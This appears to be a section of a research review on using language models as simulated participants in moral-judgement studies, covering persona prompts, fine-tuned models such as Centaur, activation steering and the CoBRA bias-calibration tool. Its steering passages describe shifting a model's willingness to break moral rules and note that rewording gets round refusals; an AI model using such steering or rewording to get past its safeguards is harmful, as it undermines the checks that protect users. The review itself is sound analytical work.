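A demographic fact can predict a person's opinion but be almost useless for predicting how context changes it. Suppose that half the population are parents, and that 15% of parents and 10% of other people would refuse to kill the gang's leader for strangers but kill him for their own family. If nobody changes in the opposite direction, the average shift is 12.5 percentage points, close to the shift Sauter and Schirmer measured. When we learn that somebody is a parent, the probability that they change their answer rises from 12.5% to 15%. Knowing whether each person is a parent removes less than 1% of the uncertainty, measured as entropy, about who changes their answer.

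The persona contains so little information that the best prediction for each parent is still "no change". To get the average right, a simulation must have a small minority of parents change their answer, but nothing in the persona indicates which ones. If the model treats parenthood as decisive, so that every simulated parent kills for the family while nobody else changes their answer, the average shift rises to 50 points.

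When a persona doesn't indicate how to answer a question, the model tends to give its ordinary answer. Park and colleagues compared survey answers from real people, simulations given those people's demographic facts, and simulations given no personal information. The demographic simulations agreed with the real people on 61% of answers and with the anonymous simulations on 75%. With the interview and survey added, they agreed more with the real people (73%) than with the anonymous simulations (64%).

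The transcripts of the two-hour interviews contained the answers to only about one in ten survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Few people telling their life story would mention whether a recording of screams would change their mind about killing a kidnapper.

Earlier judgements by the same person would be more informative. In the Moral Machine data, eight answers from each visitor were enough to improve predictions of their next five. A persona for the hostage dilemma could include the person's verdicts on other dilemmas, some neutral and some involving family. But models sometimes treat worked examples as evidence of a hidden rule. A simulated participant who had favoured family in three earlier cases might do so every time, while the real person would still hesitate over the fourth.

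## Training models on human responses

A prompt has room for only a few of a person's earlier verdicts, but fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new text, can use millions of answers from thousands of people. Fine-tuned models often predict the spread of people's answers better than the models they started from, but there is much less evidence that they predict how those answers change with context.

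### From a transcript to a trained model

Researchers first write out each participant's session as text. For the hostage dilemma, the text would contain the instructions, the description of the kidnapping and a line such as "You press K", where K stands for killing the leader. If the participant judged more dilemmas, these follow in order, each with its answer. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used transcripts like this to train Centaur, the best-known model of this kind.

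Ordinary training would correct the model's prediction of every token in the transcript. Binz and colleagues counted the error only on the participants' answers, so that the model would learn to answer as people do and not to write instructions. The error, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(rᵢ | sᵢ)

Here rᵢ is a person's answer, sᵢ is all the text before it, q is the probability the model assigned to that answer, and N is the number of answers. An answer with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30.

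Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make L smaller. Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues left those weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the new layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ eight rows, and α sets how much they contribute. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. The adapters for the whole model were 0.15% the size of the original weights. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

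### Why the best prediction is 70% and not the majority answer

Suppose that 70 out of 100 people refuse to kill the gang's leader, and that nothing in the text indicates who will refuse. If the model gives refusal a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Predicted share refusing | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 1.389 |
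| 100% | infinite |

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. Predicting the majority answer with certainty is the worst choice, because it assigns zero probability to the answer that 30 people gave.

Scoring a model by how many individual answers it guesses correctly would reward it for always choosing the most common answer. If 70% of a group answers "refuse", a model that always guesses "refuse" is right 70% of the time, but one that guesses "refuse" at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model can therefore get better at simulating a group while getting worse at guessing each member's answer.

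### What the main systems learned from

Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues first released in 2021 and described in a journal in 2025, learned from crowdsourced moral judgements. According to Schröder and colleagues, it substantially outperformed general models such as GPT-4 and adjusted its judgements to subtle changes of context. It also took on the biases and cultural limits of its training data, and Jiang and colleagues recommended combining such models with an explicit, readable representation of moral theories. Delphi's success is encouraging, but a model can give the correct verdict without predicting how many people disapprove. If a new circumstance lowers disapproval from 90% to 75%, the majority verdict stays the same, so a model could miss the change and still be correct.

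Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, and none is about moral judgement. Many are bandit tasks, in which participants choose repeatedly between options that give rewards at unknown rates.

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to a study of context. The dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 survey experiments on representative American samples. Each training example contains a person's demographics, the text they read, a question and their answer. Most experiments of this kind show different texts to randomly chosen groups, as an experiment on contextual shifts would. Kolluri and colleagues trained two small chat-tuned models, Llama 3 8B and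 Qwen2.5 14B, and called the resulting models Socrates.

### How new the test is

Researchers test a trained model on held-out data, which are answers they kept out of training. A good score proves more when those answers differ more from the training answers.

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| The person | Training covers every version of the hostage dilemma, and new people judge the same versions. |
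| The condition | Training covers the neutral version and the screams, and the test uses the family version. |
| The study | Training covers other dilemmas, some involving family, but nothing about hostages. |
| The kind of context | No training example varies whether the victim is family. |

Centaur predicted new people's answers better than both Llama before training and the specialised formulas that psychologists use. Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the formulas. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 64%, up from 56% before training. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur beat the specialised formula in all but one experiment, although the table in their preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues,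 2024), shows two exceptions.

Some of this success came from the earlier answers in each transcript, which reveal a person's habits. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur without these earlier answers. It then did only about as well as the specialised formulas, roughly halfway to the estimated noise ceiling. That result is more relevant to a moral vignette in a fresh session, where there are no earlier answers.

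A person's earlier answers may still help predict their choices when those answers come from a different task. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) used 591 people's decisions in 12 tasks to train a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The model predicted new people's choices better than Centaur did, both within and across tasks. This suggests a way to simulate particular individuals, though it requires data in which the same people judge many kinds of case.

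Kolluri and colleagues trained on 75% of the conditions in a set of experiments and predicted the responses in the other 25%. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted answers would have to move along a 0-to-1 scale to match the real distribution. For a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the predicted and actual shares of yes answers, so predicting 40% when the truth is 52% gives 0.12. Training lowered the distance on new conditions from 0.219 to 0.063. On new questions within experiments used in training, the distance after training was larger, at 0.114.

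To measure performance on new studies, they trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40. "Closeness" in the next table is 100% minus the average error on individual answers, where error is a percentage of the scale's range.

| Prediction | Distance from human distribution | Closeness to individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B before training | 0.205 | 72.9% |
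| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five worked examples | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B after training | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | |

Before training, Qwen's distribution matched human answers no better than an even spread did. Training closed about two-thirds of the gap between that and resampled human answers, the best match that sampling error allows. The model's answers moved further from individual human answers, as expected from the 70% example. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table does not show whether training a small model still beats prompting a current large one.

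Centaur also outperformed Llama in several new studies. Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur still did better when magic carpets replaced the spaceships (a loss of 0.51 against Llama's 0.63). It also did better in a bandit task with an unfamiliar number of options and on logical reasoning questions. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur captured behaviour in all six further tests, including one on moral decisions, while Llama without fine-tuning did not do so consistently. The moral test shows that training on non-moral choices can carry over to moral ones, but it measures how well the model fits people's answers, not how well it reproduces shifts in those answers.

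None of these systems has clearly passed a test on a new kind of context. Delphi comes closest, if its reported sensitivity to context extends to changes absent from its training data. In Schröder and colleagues' experiment with small edits, Centaur, which was trained on ten million human choices, was hardly more responsive to a changed meaning than ordinary Llama 3.1 70B.

### Why a good predictor can miss a shift

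The loss function helps explain this. Suppose that 40% of people would kill the leader in the neutral version and 52% in the family version. A model that predicts both shares exactly has an average loss of 0.683. A model that predicts 46% for both versions, missing the shift entirely, has a loss of 0.690, which is about 1% higher. By comparison, predicting an even split for a dilemma where 95% of people agree raises the loss from 0.199 to 0.693. Training therefore rewards accurate base judgements far more than accurate shifts, and a low average loss is weak evidence that a model has learned the shifts.

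Distances between distributions have a similar weakness. On a seven-point scale, a shift of 0.3 of a point corresponds to a distance of about 0.05. A model could ignore the text of a new condition, repeat the distribution it had learned from the experiment's other conditions, and still get a distance no larger than the 0.063 that Kolluri and colleagues achieved. They did not include such a model in their comparison. Their explanation is that models already predict how a changed text moves answers and mainly get the starting level wrong, which training corrects. Their test cannot distinguish this from a model ignoring the new text, because neither of their measures concerns the difference between two conditions.

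*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) measured that difference directly by simulating participants in vaccination trials with GPT-4o and four open models. Without data from the trial being simulated, the models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, even after training on related trials and surveys. Fine-tuning on a pilot sample from the same trial brought the predicted rates within sampling error of the real ones. But the predicted treatment effects reflected the differences between groups in the pilot, not those among the held-out participants. As far as the data could show, these predictions were no more accurate than forecasts made without any model.

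The same could easily happen with moral vignettes. In a pilot study with 100 people per version, the measured shift between versions has a standard error of about seven percentage points. A model trained on that pilot would get the base judgement roughly right but copy the error in the shift. Simulating 10,000 people with the model would then make the wrong figure look precise.

### Training on matched pairs

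One remedy is to train on both versions of many vignettes, with human answers to each. The two versions share nearly all their words, so when people's answers to them differ, the model can predict both answers accurately only by using the words that changed. Some pairs should contain edits that leave people's judgements unchanged, or the model might learn that every edit matters.

More pairs would not change the fact that missing a shift costs so little. A researcher could raise the cost by adding a second term to the loss:

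total loss = L + λ × average of (predicted shift − human shift)²

The setting λ determines how much the shifts count. In the hostage example, a model that ignores the family tie has an error of 12 points, which adds 0.0144 × λ to the loss. With λ = 10, that is about 20 times the penalty in the ordinary loss. Noise in the human data is again the danger. With about 33 people per version, as in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, sampling error alone contributes an average squared error of about 0.015, so a large λ would tend to make the model memorise chance differences. The method therefore needs either many people per version or a great many pairs.

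*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a model with a similar aim. Its simulated respondents are meant to match the average answer in each condition, the spread of answers and the size of the treatment effect. Matching the spread is sensible because, as the previous section showed, too little variation among simulated people inflates Cohen's d.

Kolluri and colleagues tried a different kind of pair, using direct preference optimisation. The model receives a description of one person, that person's answer and a different answer from someone else who read the same text. Training makes the described person's answer more likely relative to the other one. On new studies, this raised Qwen's closeness to individual answers from 72.9% to 74.0%, but it improved the distribution of answers less than ordinary fine-tuning did. On new conditions, it barely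 improved the distribution of Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.219 to 0.208 (lower is better). These pairs contrast people rather than conditions, so the results do not show how well training on pairs of conditions would work.

The mathematics suggests that such a method would exaggerate contextual shifts. Suppose each pair combines one person's answer to the family version with another person's answer to the neutral version, and the model learns to prefer the first answer when judging the family version. Among pairs in which the two answers differ, the first is to kill in 62% of cases. At the optimum, training changes the model's log-odds of killing in the family version by

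ln(0.62 / 0.38) / β

where β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. With β = 0.1, a common value, the change is 4.9, which would raise a starting share of 46% to 99%. A preference for one answer over another does not specify how many people gave it, so this kind of training is a poor substitute for a loss that targets the human shares.

### The dispute over Centaur

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) welcome Psych-101 as a resource but argue that Centaur was not severely tested, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behaviour does not explain it.

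*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the objection about testing. It distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice, given their real earlier choices, and generating a whole session, in which the model's own choices become the history. For example, in a bandit task where the better option changes halfway through, a formula that repeats the previous choice predicts most of a person's choices correctly, because people seldom switch. When the same formula generates a session by itself, it may never switch. In a task of this kind, Centaur predicted choices better than the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, but some of Centaur's simulated sessions never adapted to the change.

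Another of their tests is more relevant to contextual shifts because it used an experimental manipulation. In the horizon task, participants have either one or six free choices between two options. People with six are more willing to try the option that looks worse, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur's simulated choices did not show this effect, although the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had simulated the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two results are compatible, because a model can match people's average behaviour over all conditions without changing its behaviour between conditions as people do.

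This matters a great deal for simulated order effects, because the model's answer to the footbridge case becomes part of the prompt for the switch case, but less for a single moral vignette, where the model generates only one answer.

Science (2025) reported that critics complained Centaur could recall more digits than people can and produce superhuman reaction times. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur follows instructions. On four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to press J every time. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised formulas on all four. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices and does not truly understand the task.

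That conclusion is too strong. The remaining text still described what happened in each round, and predictions were significantly better with the original instructions than without them. The people in the data had also never received the order to press J, so training a model to predict their choices would not necessarily teach it to follow that order. But the experiment shows that Centaur can score well while making little use of the instructions. Moral experiments often change the context with a single sentence, which a model that relies mainly on earlier choices may miss.

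*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment, supports the objection about explanation, arguing that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It also notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their original claim to have a unified model of cognition when their paper appeared in a journal. Their journal paper partly answers the objection. In an experiment on choosing between two products, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple formula did not, much as Agrawal and colleagues had done with the Moral Machine. They used these choices to improve the formula until it fitted the data as well as Centaur did. In this case, a model that explains nothing by itself helped researchers find an explanation. Namazova and colleagues point out that an opaque model would be good enough for someone who only wants simulated participants, if its behaviour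 were realistic.

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Bowers and colleagues. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Binz's group did not respond to questions about a later critical study before the article was published.

### Starting from a base model or a chat-tuned one

Several studies suggest that chat tuning makes a model worse at simulating people. Binz and colleagues compared base Llama with versions tuned for following instructions, role-playing or reasoning, and none of the tuned versions predicted the choices in Psych-101 better than the base model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using Psych-201, a larger collection of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned only base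 models because of this problem, and cites evidence that post-training reduces the match with human behaviour across model families, sizes and training objectives.

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues that an earlier section introduced, gives a different answer. It combines 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, and scores how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers:

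score = 100 × (1 − distance from people's answers / distance of an even spread from people's answers)

The distance for a yes-or-no question is again the difference between the two shares, and the denominator is an average over the whole dataset. Chat-tuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 16.6 and Centaur 8.5. Both beat the base model, but Centaur also kept the base model's ability to reproduce disagreement, which chat tuning weakens. Hu and colleagues estimate that, across models, chat tuning directly adds 6.5 points, probably by improving instruction-following, and subtracts 1.7 points by making answers too uniform.

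Much of the conflict may come from how researchers obtain the predictions. On SimBench, base models and Centaur supplied the probabilities of the answer letters. Chat-tuned models instead stated percentages, such as 30% for A and 70% for B, because this gave much better results for them. In the terms of the previous section, the chat-tuned models were forecasting a survey and the others were playing participants. Psych-101 tests how well models play participants, so both findings can be right. A researcher who plans to fine-tune on individual answers has good reason to start from a base model, while one who only wants to forecast a group's answers may do better with a large chat-tuned model that states percentages.

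Moral choices are among the harder human responses for language models to simulate. The leading models that Hu and colleagues tested did worse on the Moral Machine and on risky choices than on ordinary opinion surveys, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8 overall. Asking for the answers of a particular group also lowered the leading models' scores, by an average of 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues had selected questions on which such groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

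SimBench cannot show which kind of model is better at simulating contextual shifts, because it scores each question separately. It would treat the neutral and family versions of the hostage dilemma as two unrelated questions and would not score the 12-point difference between them.

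## Setting the strength of a context effect directly

Prompting and fine-tuning can change how far a model's judgement shifts with context, but neither lets a researcher choose the size of the shift in advance. Researchers can use activation steering to try to set this size directly. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with a change of context, then add more or less of it while the model runs.

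### Finding the direction

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. Sauter and Schirmer used the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose lists contain 4,096 numbers. They recorded the list h at the last token of the prompt for the neutral and the changed version of each dilemma, and subtracted one from the other:

uᵢ = h(v(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ)

Both versions of the hostage dilemma contain a gang, a leader and a possible killing. Subtraction should cancel most of that and leave whatever the family adds. One dilemma's difference still contains details peculiar to that story, so they averaged over 106 dilemmas, separately for each kind of change:

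s = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = max(0, p(a\* | v(xᵢ)) − p(a\* | xᵢ))

The weight w is the model's shift towards breaking the rule. A dilemma on which the model shifted by 20 points counts four times as much as one on which it shifted by 5, and one on which it shifted by −10 has a weight of zero.

To steer the model, they added the direction s with a strength α at every token, then rescaled the result to its original length:

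ĥ = h + αs

h′ = ĥ × ‖h‖ / ‖ĥ‖

In two dimensions, adding twice the direction s = (1, 0) to activity of (3, 4) gives (5, 4). Rescaling this to the original length of 5 gives about (3.9, 3.1), so the activity turns towards s without growing.

Sauter and Schirmer tested this on 32 dilemmas they kept out of the averaging. They steered the changed version of each dilemma at 11 strengths from −5 to 5, compared it with the unsteered neutral version, and fitted a straight line to the shifts. The last two columns below are calculated from those lines.

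| Change to the dilemma | Shift at α = 0 | Added per unit of α | Shift at α = −5 | Shift at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit spelled out | 8.9 points | 2.2 | −2.1 | 19.9 |
| Vivid suffering | 2.4 points | 2.6 | −10.6 | 15.4 |
| Someone close affected | 5.8 points | 1.7 | −2.7 | 14.3 |

The effect is reliable on average, since the 95% interval for each slope excludes zero. For all three kinds of change, written instructions enlarged the shifts less than steering at α = 5 did. One such instruction told the model that moral obligations are often deeper towards people close to us. An instruction also has no number to adjust, so a researcher who wants half the effect has to keep rewording it.

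Sauter and Schirmer report that steering also lowers scores on other benchmarks by 1 to 3 percentage points. That is about right for general knowledge, where accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, falls from 68.8% to 65.7% in the worst case. But it understates the loss on moral questions. The average score over the five parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, falls by up to 4 points, even though two of the parts could hardly get worse because they score about 50% at every strength, roughly what guessing would give. On the part about everyday moral judgements, setting the suffering direction to −5 lowers accuracy from 70.8% to 58.6%.

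### Sensitivity to context or willingness to break rules

A model that ignored context would answer both versions of a dilemma alike, so its shift would be zero. At α = −5 the shifts go past zero. With vivid suffering in the text, the steered model breaks the rule about 11 points less often than the unsteered model does in the neutral version, which is hard to describe as reduced sensitivity to context. A simpler explanation is that the direction encodes willingness to break the rule. In the dilemmas used to find the direction, context and rule-breaking always rose together, because the weighting excluded every case in which they did not.

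A control experiment supports this explanation. Sauter and Schirmer also steered the neutral versions, which contain no added benefit, suffering or family tie. Rule-breaking rose by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit of α for the three directions. These slopes are at least as large as those for the changed versions, with overlapping intervals, so the effect does not depend on the text containing the added context. Sauter and Schirmer describe this as simulating the context, and the data allow that reading, since the added direction may work like a hint that there is a good reason to break the rule.

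In practical use, an assistant with a fixed setting would apply it to every prompt, so both versions of a dilemma would be steered. Based on the fitted lines, steering both at −5 would give an estimated contextual shift of 11.0 points for a benefit, 4.5 for suffering and 7.8 for someone close, compared with 9.5, 3.5 and 6.3 when neither is steered. The model would respond to context about as much as before, but its base judgement would fall by 10 to 14 points.

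A clearer test would use context that counts in favour of the rule. Suppose a new version of the hostage dilemma describes the gang leader's death in painful detail, and the unsteered model becomes less willing to kill him. A positive α should then make the model even less willing if the direction encodes sensitivity to context, but more willing if it encodes rule-breaking.

Studies of other traits suggest further checks. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) took a direction from the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, and applied it to different games. In a game about trust, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the player's money to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. Answers to three placebo questions hardly changed, so the direction was not just raising every number the model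 produced. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built a similar safeguard into the way they found a direction. In 14 models, they contrasted moral violations, such as harming someone, with breaches of social convention, so that the direction would be less likely to encode rule-breaking in general.

A steered model's written reasons may also help show whether the effect is specific or general. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering towards altruism changed the model's explanations as well as its choices. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response at a strength of 3 and almost never without steering. If a model steered along the family direction began to cite loyalty to justify killing the gang leader, even when the hostages are strangers, that would suggest a specific effect, whereas saying that rules matter less would suggest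 a general one. Written reasons may not match the cause of a choice, so this could only supplement the other tests.

The dilemmas share a direction for each kind of context, but that direction represents the context only partly, because most of what a change of context does inside the model is particular to the story. The cosine similarity between the differences for two randomly chosen dilemmas averaged 0.20 for benefits, 0.20 for suffering and 0.13 for close relationships, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

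Low agreement of this kind tends to make steering unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average, answers moved the intended way, but about a third moved the opposite way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. Steering worked best on sets where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Collecting more pairs would probably not help much, because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that for most sets the average direction largely stopped changing after 100 to 150 pairs.

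### Matching people's average but not their pattern

The fitted lines give the values of α at which the model's average shifts would equal those in the human survey. Steering only the changed versions, a researcher would set α to about 3.8 for close relationships, 3.1 for suffering, and near zero for benefits. The human averages, however, come from a different set of dilemmas.

The model could match people's average shift and still differ from them on individual dilemmas. Suppose people shift by 20 points on one dilemma and 4 on another, while the model shifts by 4 and 8. Adding 6 points to both of the model's shifts raises its average from 6 to 12, the same as people's, but the model still shifts more on the dilemma where people shift less. Adding the same amount to every one of the model's shifts doesn't change their correlation with people's shifts. Before steering, this correlation was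 −0.17 for benefits, 0.19 for suffering and 0.16 for close relationships. With 20 dilemmas, these values are indistinguishable from no relation.

In practice, steering does not shift the model's answers by exactly the same amount on every dilemma, but nothing in the method would make the differences between dilemmas match those in people. The weights come from the model's own shifts, so the direction mostly reflects the dilemmas that already moved the model. Using human shifts as the weights would be an obvious improvement. This would require human answers to both versions of about a hundred dilemmas, from enough people that the weights were not mostly sampling error.

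### CoBRA: measure, adjust, measure again

*CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) automates the choice of setting. The researcher specifies how strongly a simulated participant should show a bias, and the program measures the bias, adjusts the model and measures again until the result is close to the target. It measures each of four biases with two classic experiments.

| Bias | Experiments adapted as prompts |
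|---|---|
| Deference to authority | Milgram's obedience experiment; the Stanford prison experiment |
| Following the majority | Asch's experiment on judging lines; hotel guests who reuse towels |
| Favouring confirmation | Wason's card task; choosing articles on a disputed topic |
| Framing | The disease problem; a decision about insurance |

Some of the adaptations are loose. In the version of Milgram's experiment, the participant is given a claim attributed to an expert, such as that the Earth is flat, and says how far they agree. There are no shocks and no victim, so the scores may be weak evidence of whether a simulated participant would obey an order to hurt someone.

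Each question has five possible answers, scored from 4 for the most biased to 0 for the least. The bias index is the average score, weighted by the model's probabilities:

index = average over questions of (4p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ + p₄)

If the model gives the five answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, that question scores 2.95.

The program can adjust the model in three ways. It can add an instruction to show the bias at a stated percentage, such as 35%. It can steer the model's internal activity. Or it can fine-tune one copy of the model to show the bias and another to resist it, then add a multiple of the difference between their weights to the original weights θ:

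θ′ = θ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

Safety-trained models often refuse an instruction to be biased, so a steering direction taken from such instructions might encode refusal. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues compared model activity under an instruction to have the bias, no instruction, and an instruction not to have it. They steered with the direction that accounted for most of the variation in the differences between these conditions.

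One form of their steering comes closer to adjusting sensitivity than simple addition does:

h′ = h + λ|⟨h, v⟩|v

Here v is the bias direction, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how much of it the current activity already contains. When a text has little to do with the bias, the model's activity should barely change. In the hostage dilemma, this might enlarge the response to the family without changing the response to the neutral version, though only a test on neutral vignettes could confirm it.

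On four open models, all three methods gave fairly steady control. The rank correlation between the setting and the index averaged 0.86 for numbered instructions, 0.91 for fine-tuning and 0.94 for simple addition. Control was weaker on Wason's card task, where correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.75. Settings for the framing bias also transferred from the insurance question to the disease question, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two questions share a layout and have almost the same five answers.

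A test with free writing is more persuasive. Liu and colleagues set five simulated social media users to different levels of following the majority, showed them up to 15 gloomy posts and asked each to write one. The users with higher settings wrote gloomier posts, which shows that the setting affects more than multiple-choice answers. The experiment had no human participants, so we don't know whether real people with a stronger tendency to follow the majority would differ by the same amount.

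### The economist and the shopkeeper

The case for such a program rests partly on a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, which tested whether ordinary personas control a framing effect. Each model answered 15 questions ten times as a pharmacy shopkeeper, ten times as an economics professor, and ten times with no persona. Liu and colleagues expected framing to affect the professor less, as earlier work had found for people with economic training. Scores run from −2, a strong preference for the option worded as a loss, to +2, a strong preference for the option worded as a gain.

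| Model | Economist | Shopkeeper | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that only GPT-4o mini behaved as expected, but even that is doubtful. With 150 answers per condition, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.17, so GPT-4o mini's gap of 0.33 between economist and shopkeeper could be chance. The uncertainty is larger still because the answers come from only 15 questions. The personas also differ in more than profession. The printed shopkeeper prompt describes "John Lin" in the third person, while the economist prompt addresses the model as "you".

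The evidence that models disagree with one another is stronger. For each persona, the four models' patterns of answers differed by more than chance would explain. They differed most when given no persona, so adding a persona reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

The question itself has a larger problem. It describes a disease expected to kill 600 people and offers programme A, which "Will save 200 people", and programme B, which "Will result in 400 people dying". Unlike the groups in the original experiment, the model reads both wordings at once. Neither programme involves a gamble, and both have the same result.

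The pilot therefore measures which of two descriptions a model prefers when it can compare them. Somebody who does the subtraction will say that the programmes are equivalent, but the same person might well have favoured the gamble after reading only about deaths, as in the original version. Evidence that economists resist framing in other experiments does not show how they would answer this question, and without human answers to it, it is impossible to tell whether the personas succeeded. The pilot supports the claim that a short persona description does not make different models behave alike, but it does not show that personas fail to reproduce the human framing effect.

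The version of the question used for calibration also gives participants no way to prefer the loss wording. Its five answers run from a strong preference for the gain wording to no preference, so the index cannot record a reversed effect. A researcher who asks for a framing effect of 2.6 gets a participant who, on average, falls between a slight and a moderate preference for the gain wording. That number cannot be converted into the 50-point gap between groups in the original experiment. To set the program to a human level, the researcher would need people's answers to the same questions, or would have to replace the questions with separate gain and loss versions and measure the difference.

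### Who should choose the setting

In a simulation, the researcher should use human data to choose the setting before running the main experiment. Liu and colleagues warn that researchers could otherwise adjust the bias until the expected result appears. They recommend registering the settings in advance, varying them systematically and reporting them all.

An assistant that gives advice has no such target. Sauter and Schirmer distinguish three views of how it should treat context: it should decline moral dilemmas, follow rules consistently, or respond to circumstances as people do.

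The best argument for declining to answer is that people disagree about the right answer. A widely used assistant would also give the same questionable advice to everyone who asked, whereas a friend with odd views about family loyalty misleads only a few people. Sauter and Schirmer think refusal is not enough, because users can get round it by rewording their requests and because assistants increasingly take part in decisions that have a moral side. For example, a program that helps allocate hospital beds compares patients' claims even if nobody describes the choice as a moral dilemma.

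The case for consistency is strongest where an institution owes equal treatment to applicants who describe the same facts differently. Consistency also makes a system easier to check. *DeFrame* (2026) gives the example of a model that responds differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", so a test with only one wording could miss the bias. In experiments with eight models, taking the alternative wording into account reduced both the inconsistency and the overall bias. But such a system might be too rigid, as mentioned earlier, and treat a parent who smuggles medicine for a dying child like any other smuggler. It would help if the assistant asked about missing facts, but that would not settle how much those facts should count.

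Human-like sensitivity to context would be useful because hardly anyone could write out a complete moral framework for an assistant to follow, and sensitivity learned from people could stand in for one. Somebody who mentions that the patient is their mother, for example, expects this to matter. But people disagree, and some of the shifts in their judgements may be prejudice. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating their own survey as an ideal, since its participants came mostly from Western, educated populations and favoured those close to them. Users would also have a reason to invent suffering if vivid accounts of it swayed the assistant.

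The right setting may depend on the system's role, as suggested earlier. A public agency could then publish which circumstances count as reasons, and a personal assistant could let its user decide how much family ties matter, within limits the developer sets for serious harm. Activation steering, as tested so far, is a poor tool for either purpose. An operator who used it to strengthen the model's response to suffering would also make the model more willing to break rules when no suffering had been described. Anyone with access to the model's weights could also reverse the steering or make it much stronger.

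## When a match with human data justifies trust in a simulation

Researchers build simulated participants by prompting, training or steering language models, and they justify all of them by comparing their answers with people's. A match supports only the kind of claim that the comparison tested. A model that ranks acts from good to bad as people do may still not shift its judgements as people do when the context changes.

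### Six kinds of match

The table runs from the least demanding match to the most demanding.

| What matches | What it would mean for the hostage dilemma |
|---|---|
| Average judgements | Across many dilemmas, the model approves most of the acts that people approve of most. |
| Contrasts between conditions | Threatening the reader's family raises the share who kill by about as much in the model as in people. |
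| Spread of answers | Simulated participants disagree about the killing as much as people do. |
| Relations among measures | Those who doubt that the gang would free anyone are less willing to kill, in the model as in people. |
| Individuals | The simulated nurse changes her answer for her own family if the real nurse does. |
| New contexts | The match holds for a change of context that played no part in building or choosing the simulation. |

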